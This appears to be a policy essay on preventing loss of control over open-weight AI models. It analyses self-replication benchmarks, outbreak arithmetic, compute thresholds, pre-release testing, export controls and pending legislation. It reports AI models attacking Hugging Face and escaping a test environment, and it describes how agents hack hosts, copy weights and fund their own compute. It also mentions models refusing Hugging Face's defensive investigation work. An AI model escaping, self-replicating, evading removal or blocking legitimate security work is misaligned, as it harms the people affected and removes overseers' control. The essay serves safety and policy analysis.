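*We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*, a 2025 post, disputes the view that loss of control is "mainly a labs problem". Its author asked several researchers about open models in August 2024 and was surprised how few were worried. Most expected the danger to appear first inside the leading companies, which would then choose or be forced to stop publishing weights. The post objects that companies might not report what they saw, that researchers have not agreed on what would count as a serious sign,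 that one developer could keep publishing, and that governments have not promised to intervene.

Events since then give the first objection mixed support. OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, but only five days after Hugging Face made the attack public. However, Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions that OpenAI had disclosed another incident the day before, in which an unreleased model escaped its test environment.

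The post quotes Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who argued that open models should be safer against unintended harm because more people can examine them. That is a reason to expect people to find faults, but it doesn't ensure that everyone who runs the model will act on them.

The post's main claim, that some operators will take no precautions at all, is hard to dispute. ChaosGPT was an early example. More recently, a developer called Sigil published Automaton, a program meant to let an AI agent pay for its own computer, improve itself and make copies of itself. Its description reads "No human operator required". *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines the prospect of AI systems that could support themselves this way, and notes that people are already setting agents to earn money by trading and freelancing.

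Replying in the comments, a researcher who develops ways to control AI pointed out that this research has to assume a willing developer, because nobody else would use its results. The researcher also argued that the world is better off if the more powerful developers control their models, even if others don't, because controlled models can defend against uncontrolled ones and compete with them for resources.

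Kokotajlo gave a stronger version of this reply in an exchange that the 2026 sequel describes. He expected governments with the best closed models to be able to neutralise any threat from open ones. The sequel objects that this would require worldwide surveillance of open-model users, which no country could set up alone, especially not within a couple of years.

Both have a point, because how much surveillance is needed depends on the threat. An AI that needs 80,000 chips is easier to find than a virologist with one rented server, so defenders could look for the AI by watching large data centres and leave most users alone. But Kokotajlo assumes that governments can trust their own strongest models. If those models are misaligned too, using them against an open model could make things worse.

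### Could a model keep itself running?

To survive without human help, a model would have to obtain computers, copy itself onto them, and stay there after people tried to remove it. Researchers have tested parts of this under controlled conditions. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 of 32 AI systems could copy themselves, including one with only 14 billion weights. *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark for the same ability, found significant obstacles to keeping the process going.

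The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a set of simplified tasks called RepliBench to test models' ability to self-replicate. In 2025, Black, Stickland and colleagues, who created it, concluded that the five models they tested posed no credible threat of self-replication but were improving quickly. According to the AISI trends report, the best model's score on 11 of the tests rose from below 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves and keep running. AISI thought them unlikely to self-replicate successfully in real conditions and had seen no model try to do so without instructions.

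In the most recent of these tests, Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), AI agents had to break into deliberately vulnerable computers and start a working copy of a model there. Palisade's summary reports a 33% success rate for an open Qwen model with 27 billion weights, running on a single chip. According to The Decoder, the closed Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 81% of the time, up from about 5% for an earlier Claude model a year before. Closed models can't access their own weights, so Claude copied Qwen's. Its score therefore measures skill at breaking in and is little evidence of whether Claude itself could escape.

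Whether such copies would spread depends on how quickly defenders remove them. Let R be the average number of new copies that each copy makes before someone shuts it down:

R = attempts before removal × chance that each attempt succeeds.

If defenders allow each copy two attempts, a success rate of 33% gives an R of 0.66. The outbreak then ends after about three copies in total, including the original. At 81%, R is 1.62, and the tenth generation has about 124 copies. If defenders respond twice as fast and allow only one attempt, R falls to 0.81 and the outbreak ends. Real computers are harder to break into than Palisade's targets, so real success rates would be lower, but an agent might also get more than two attempts.

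Larger models would have more trouble covering their running costs. At $2 per chip-hour, the small Qwen model would cost $48 a day to run on its one chip. At $5 per chip-hour, a model of Kimi K3's size would cost $960 a day. An agent that earned $100 a day could keep the small model running but not the large one. It might steal computing power instead, but servers that can hold a model like Kimi K3 are few and valuable, and their owners would probably notice. The models that could most easily support themselves are therefore the least able to overpower anyone. Palisade warns that this may change because small open models are improving quickly.

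Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025. They rated the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", and the evidence for autonomous replication only "speculative", because the two studies they reviewed on it had opposite findings. These labels describe the quality of the evidence and are not probabilities. No study received a high mark for realism, and the reviewers doubt that researchers could responsibly run a highly realistic study of the most dangerous abilities.

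Criminals who deploy such agents on purpose are probably the greater danger for now, as outside experts told Live Science (*AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*). People can clean infected computers, as they do after an ordinary computer worm. An outbreak would become unrecoverable only if the agents also improved faster than defenders could remove them, and none of these tests measured that.

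### How openness could move the point of no return later

Open weights may also strengthen defenders, a main argument of Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July signed by NVIDIA, OpenAI, Google, Meta and well over a hundred others. The letter admits that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But it argues that defenders need models comparable to the attackers', and that many outside researchers will find and fix more faults than one company can. It adds that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect.

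Amodei disputes that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop or helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely. Both sides have money at stake. Many of the signers sell chips, cloud services or products built on open models, while Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

The letter's best example is defence against hacking. When Hugging Face investigated the July attack, it had to give an AI model large amounts of the attacker's real code. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus and Fable models refused much of this work. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2 on its own machines, and AI agents worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. None of the stolen credentials in those records left the company. Willison called the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is making software harder to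 secure.

GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models at hacking, so this benefit did not require the strongest model. Anthropic could have provided some of the same benefit by approving Hugging Face's investigators in advance, although the credentials would have passed through Anthropic's servers. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on closed models.

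Finding unknown flaws before attackers do is harder, and defenders do need a model at least as good as the attackers' for that. But if the attackers' best model is open, defenders already have it too. Publishing a stronger model helps both sides. It helps defenders catch up only when attackers have a better private model, such as a stolen one or one that a hostile government built.

Safety researchers need access to weights of some kind, because they can't study a model's internal workings through a chat window. In one project, an AISI team that does this work built probes, small programs that check a model's internal activity for signs that it is deliberately doing badly on a test. The probes worked well on small models at every level of difficulty but were less accurate on a larger model with a more complicated task.

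Researchers can develop their methods on weaker models, many of which are already public, but they have to check the results on the strongest ones. A company could let selected researchers do those checks on its own machines. It would have to trust them, and they would need its permission to publish anything that embarrassed it, which is a real drawback that open weights avoid.

**Ordinary business use** rarely needs the strongest weights either. The letter itself recommends using the largest models only for the hardest problems and smaller, specialised ones for everything else.

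Learning from failure is the benefit of open releases most relevant to the point of no return. Some people on LessWrong argue that steady open releases are safer than secret progress, because someone will soon try the worst uses of each new model and the world will see the damage while it is still limited. A closed model may seem harmless only because nobody has yet given it a harmful instruction, and its abilities could grow a great deal before anyone outside the company finds out.

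Learning from the failures of public models works best if models improve in small steps and people respond after each one. If a new training method suddenly made every public model much more dangerous, the first failure might be large. People would also learn little from hacking and fraud about an AI that behaves well until it is ready to take over. The models have to be strong enough to do noticeable harm, but they need not be the strongest available. The same failure can be more useful in a closed model, if the company reports it, because the company can then withdraw the model.

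## Which rules could act before the irreversible step?

Once weights are public, their developer can no longer obey an order to withdraw them, so a rule has to take effect before publication. It should bind even the least cautious developer, because one release is enough to make a capability public. It should also account for abilities that people will draw out of the weights after release.

How much a rule reduces the risk of a dangerous release depends on which developers it binds. Suppose, using invented figures, that ten developers each have a model that is too dangerous to publish. Five are careful and each have a 5% chance of publishing it by mistake, and five are careless and each have a 20% chance. The chance that at least one publishes is about 75%. Voluntary rules tend to attract careful developers, but perfectly restraining those five would lower the chance only to 67%. Perfectly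 restraining the careless five would lower it to 23%.

### What should a rule measure?

In a 2025 debate on LessWrong, one participant wanted developers to stop publishing weights before models became capable of full autonomous replication and adaptation, meaning they could copy themselves and keep running without human help. Another objected that people might draw out this ability long after a model's release, and proposed limits based on training compute and perplexity instead.

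Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is when it predicts text, so a lower figure is better. At each point in a passage, the model gives every possible next token a probability. If p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

A model that gave three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4. On average, it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

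Both measures describe what pretraining put into the weights, whether or not anyone knows how to bring it out. Neither figure for the original weights of Llama 3.1 405B changed when people learned to turn those weights into a reasoning model.

But perplexity depends on the test passages and on how the model divides text into tokens, and nobody knows which value corresponds to a dangerous model. Average perplexity on ordinary text would also hardly change if a developer filtered virology out of the training data, so the developer would get no credit for the filtering under this rule.

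Training compute is easier to check. A common rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × weights used for each token × training tokens.

Llama 3.1 405B learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, which makes about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the 10²⁵ line in European law but below the 10²⁶ line in a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026. The formula also gives the amount of text that other models would need to reach each line:

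| Model | Weights used for each token | Tokens to reach 10²⁵ | Tokens to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Qwen model in Palisade's replication test | 27 billion | 62 trillion | 617 trillion |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 16 trillion | 160 trillion |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 4 trillion | 41 trillion |

Kimi K3 would need about ten times as much training text as Llama to reach the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations through pretraining alone. Reinforcement learning adds to the total, but Kimi K3, one of the strongest open models of 2026, could plausibly still fall below the threshold.

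A fixed compute limit also becomes looser over time, because the compute needed for a given ability falls. If the LessWrong estimate of a 44- to 60-fold fall each year is roughly right, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations a year later using about 2 × 10²⁴.

The participant who wanted the red line replied that policymakers would never adopt perplexity as a measure. They might adopt compute, but it was already too late to ban Llama 3. That left a red line at replication, which the participant hoped and expected models would reach well before they could take over.

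A compute limit could exempt models that are already public and still apply to the next ones, so the point about Llama 3 isn't decisive. A red line against models that can copy themselves is easier to explain, and it could catch a small model like the Qwen one in the table, which a compute limit would miss. But a model that can't copy itself on release day may be able to later, and a model can help someone make a virus without being able to copy itself. A more workable rule would use compute to decide which large models need testing, add smaller ones that do unusually well on dangerous tasks, and base the decision to publish on the test results plus a safety margin.

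### Mandatory testing

In his July 2026 statement on Anthropic's website, Dario Amodei proposed mandatory pre-release tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would cover hacking, biology and alignment. He supported exempting less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He opposed a ban on open weights and wanted to use the tests to determine whether open models are riskier.

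OpenAI, his main competitor, wants something similar. In September it asked Congress for mandatory national rules that would require models to pass evaluations before deployment, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Senator Adam Schiff (2026) argued that the law should require independent monitors at all AI companies.

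Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, including in China. Otherwise, a testing requirement would mostly bind developers who already test.

Equal treatment of open and closed models is harder to defend, because a developer can't withdraw an open model after it passes testing and is released. A fair test of an open model would therefore include worst-case fine-tuning and a safety margin for methods developed after release, and someone other than the developer would set that margin. Amodei's proposal doesn't specify these details.

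Whether a rule can act before release also depends on who has to prove what. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. According to the Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026), the draft would allow a launch to be blocked if there were a risk that the model would kill or injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft could make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. A government that must show a model is dangerous before blocking it can't act on abilities that nobody has drawn out yet, whereas a developer who must show an adequate safety margin has to take them into account.

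### Waiting, and releasing in tiers

OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2 in stages over nine months in 2019, starting with smaller versions so that it could look for problems before releasing the largest. Staged release now usually means that a company first lets a few trusted customers use a model through an interface, then opens it to the public, and perhaps allows fine-tuning later. A developer can reverse all of these steps but can't reverse publishing the weights, so a regulator should ask how long a developer should wait before publishing them.

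The earlier formula for the first release that matters gives a rough answer. If every open developer waits W months after finishing a model, the lag behind closed models grows from L to L + W. Later methods still add g months of progress. If people need R months to recognise a danger and respond, the shortest sufficient wait is

W = R + g − L.

With R at 5 months, the formula gives these waits:

| Lag without waiting | Later methods add 2 months | Later methods add 6 months | Later methods add 9 months |
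|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 months | 8 months | 11 months |
| 6 months | 1 month | 5 months | 8 months |

Z.ai waited two weeks before publishing GLM-5.3. A company that waited eight months alone would publish an outdated model and lose customers, but if all open developers waited equally long, none would fall behind the others. The formula also depends on closed developers continuing to advance and reporting what they find.

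*Beyond the Binary* proposes a tiered approach in which developers open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can manage its risks, which puts the burden of proof on them. It also notes that some of the ten most downloaded open text models are about 400 times larger than others, so a single rule for all of them would make little sense. Most small models could stay open with no new paperwork.

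Tse and colleagues' green, yellow and red zones are an example of how tiers might work in practice. But those zones are voluntary. Tiers would restrain the least cautious developer only if an outside body assigned them and could block a release.

### Export controls

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreigner use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). If Anthropic had already published the weights, the order would have achieved almost nothing. Khawam concludes that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

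Computer chips are one such chokepoint. Amodei wants the United States to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling. His main reason is military, since he fears that an authoritarian government will build the strongest AI in secret. He adds that fewer chips would also hold back models that American law can't reach. These controls would restrict Chinese developers without needing their consent, but they wouldn't restrict a careless developer in America.

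Chip controls could also give more warning by lengthening the lag. In the earlier example, with a lag of 6 months and later gains of 9 months, the first release that matters came 3 months before closed models revealed the danger. If the controls doubled the lag to 12 months, that release would come 3 months after. Chip controls would do much less to stop people improving weights that are already public, since fine-tuning takes few chips.

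Amodei also wants to stop industrial-scale distillation, which he thinks brings Chinese models to within a few months of American ones. Doing so might also lengthen the lag, but it would do little to prevent small-scale distillation after release, because no company could reliably detect as few as the 1,000 requests used to create s1.

AsiaOne reports that China's draft controls of October 2026 cover malware generators and tools for finding software flaws, and cite possible attacks on critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems. The draft was still open for public comment in late October.

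If Chinese officials counted publishing weights as an export, the draft could bind Moonshot and Z.ai, which American lawmakers can't easily regulate. Its reach would also depend on how officials classified a general model that can find software flaws among many other things. A narrow reading would cover only specialised hacking tools, not Kimi or GLM, while a broad one might stop China's leading companies from publishing their best models at all. The draft covers only hacking, so it would do nothing about biological risks. A ban based on what a product does now would also miss what people could later train it to do.

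### The law in December 2026

**In the European Union**, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from some documentation duties, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* says this exemption ends when a model poses systemic risk. Its developer must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights against theft, just as the developer of a closed model must.

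The EU AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based, so in theory it can bind a careless developer abroad. But developers don't need official approval before they publish. The European Commission can ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but this works only for closed models.

The Act deals only partly with later gains. The voluntary code that accompanies it calls for a safety margin to cover improvements made after a model is assessed, but doesn't set the margin's size. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes over its developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Nous Research almost certainly used less than 5% when it turned Llama 3.1 405B into a reasoning model. The threshold spares hobbyists paperwork they couldn't manage, but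 it also allows a model to change greatly without anyone having to assess it again.

**In the United States**, no federal law requires a developer to test a model before publishing its weights. President Trump signed an executive order in mid-2026 setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, Roll Call reported. The White House finished a framework for the tests in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The reviews do not cover open models, and クラウド Watch's *オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き* (2026) calls this a strange place to draw the line. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

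Three proposals in Congress would go further. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| Proposal | Who would test models | Power before release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block a release |
| MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December | Independent organisations | Developers need approval for each advanced model |
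| FRONTIER Act, introduced in July and since revised | Independent organisations | The government can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE and MONITOR proposals have the right basic design for open weights because they would let the government block a release before it happens. SAFE would also let the government limit how fast a company's models improve. Its sponsors promise emergency powers against models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to the announcement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). These powers may be of little use for open models, which may pose no immediate danger before release, the only time an order could still stop them.

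Most of SAFE's measures would also start only 18 months after passage, as Hashim and colleagues point out. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028. If open models trail closed ones by six months, open developers could have released models by then that match the best closed ones of January 2028, unless the emergency powers stopped them.

The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines "deploy" to include making a model available for others to copy or modify, which plainly covers open weights. A company that already sells access to a model and then publishes the weights has made a "substantial modification" and must report on the risks again. But the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that developers must publish these reports "before or when" they deploy a model, so a report could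 appear on the same day as the weights, too late to change the decision to release them.

The strictest duties in the July text, including independent assessment, apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A company that gives away its best models may find it easier than most to stay below the revenue threshold. Regulators could raise the 10²⁶ compute threshold but not lower it, even though developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with less compute.

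The text, however, disregards risks from public information only if that information is available from a source other than an AI model of this kind. For information, at least, a developer couldn't excuse a dangerous release by pointing to an earlier one. This would limit how much risk could build up through successive releases that each add a little. The wording is less clear for practical help with weapons, which counts only if it "is not publicly available".

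Older proposals had trouble with open weights too. A California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to build in a "full shutdown" capability, which caused debate about open-source development (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Lawmakers later limited the duty to copies under the developer's control, and the governor vetoed the bill in 2024. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026). A shutdown duty can either ban open releases of those systems, as this one would if read literally, or leave them unrestricted, as it would if it applied only to copies the developer runs.

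A 2025 bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would have barred developers from deploying the largest models, including through open-source release, unless they took part in a federal evaluation programme, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

Liability also depends on who counts as the developer of an altered model. SAFE would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. In a draft statute by the policy analyst Dean W. Ball, anyone who fine-tunes a model is the developer of the fine-tuned version. That seems fair to the original company, but it could leave victims with a claim against an anonymous hobbyist.

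**In China**, the main rules on generative AI date from 2023 and cover both open and closed models. *Beyond the Binary* describes them as mostly covering content, intellectual property and users' rights, and less so testing for unexpected behaviour. The October draft would be the first Chinese rule in this group aimed at a dangerous ability.

### The case against restriction

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that American limits would keep capable models from malicious people, who could get comparable ones elsewhere. Hall (2026), in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, quotes him asking, "What's the alternative?" Usage figures support his concern, since seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese and open.

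This is a strong objection to rules that restrain only American developers, and an even stronger one to banning American companies from using Chinese models. Some US officials were reportedly considering such a ban in July. Amodei opposes it because attackers are unlikely to be law-abiding American businesses. The objection is weaker against chip controls or an agreement with China, because these could affect the developers Stoica worries about.

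Stoica also questions leaving the most powerful AI to a few companies. Restrictions could give those companies, or the governments that license them, great influence over who uses AI and for what. They could use a safety rule to keep out competitors, and outsiders would struggle to check their reasons. A licensing system therefore needs published criteria, a right of appeal and evaluators with no stake in the result. Even then, it would concentrate power more than open release does, and people who fear a tyrannical government more than a terrorist may reasonably reject it.

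Research would suffer too. Hanna Foerster, who studies computer science at Cambridge, told Hall that some companies give special access to researchers working on defence, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. Open models give these academics another option. A rule could require companies to give access to qualified researchers, but the companies would still know what those researchers were working on.

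The economic losses are harder to estimate. *Beyond the Binary* cites a study's estimate that open-source software will contribute about 2.2% of national GDP in the long run, but says there is little evidence about advanced open models. Restricting only the strongest models would cost much less than a general ban, because most businesses can use smaller ones. Amodei, whose company competes with open models, agrees that open models without dangerous abilities are a public good.

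Foerster also argues that much of the danger lies in the software around a model, which can turn a chatbot into an agent. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face concludes that safety rules should cover the whole system, including the permissions it receives. Such rules would help with businesses that deploy agents openly, but they wouldn't restrain attackers, who can write or download this software in private. By contrast, only a few organisations can train the strongest models.

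### What an international agreement would have to cover

Governments have made little progress on this. Sixty-four signatories endorsed open-source AI at the Paris summit in February 2025. *Beyond the Binary* notes that the United States and Britain did not sign, and that the declaration did not address the particular problems of advanced models. Hall expected AI safety to come up when Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026. Amodei thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because preventing them is in China's interest too.

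An agreement would need to include at least the United States and China, and eventually every country where a company can train a model near the frontier. Otherwise a developer could move to a country outside it, or a government could profit by allowing what the others forbid. The members would have to agree on which models need testing, how testers should fine-tune them, how large a safety margin to leave and how long to wait before publishing. They would also need a rule for retrained models. A company might take published weights that passed the tests, make them much more capable and publish the result, perhaps using too little compute to count as a developer under the original rule.

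Inspectors may struggle to find secret training, but everyone can see when a company publishes weights, though by then it is too late to undo the breach. To enforce the agreement, members would therefore have to inspect the largest developers beforehand or threaten penalties severe enough to deter a release. They would also need common standards for protecting closed weights, since a thief could publish them.

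New methods are the hardest to regulate, because a single paper can lead to better versions of models that are already public, as DeepSeek's did for Llama. An agreement could ask researchers to show dangerous results to evaluators before publishing. But that would restrict papers as well as models, and many researchers who would accept limits on the largest releases would refuse it. If the agreement did not cover methods, its members would have to set larger safety margins and keep more models closed.
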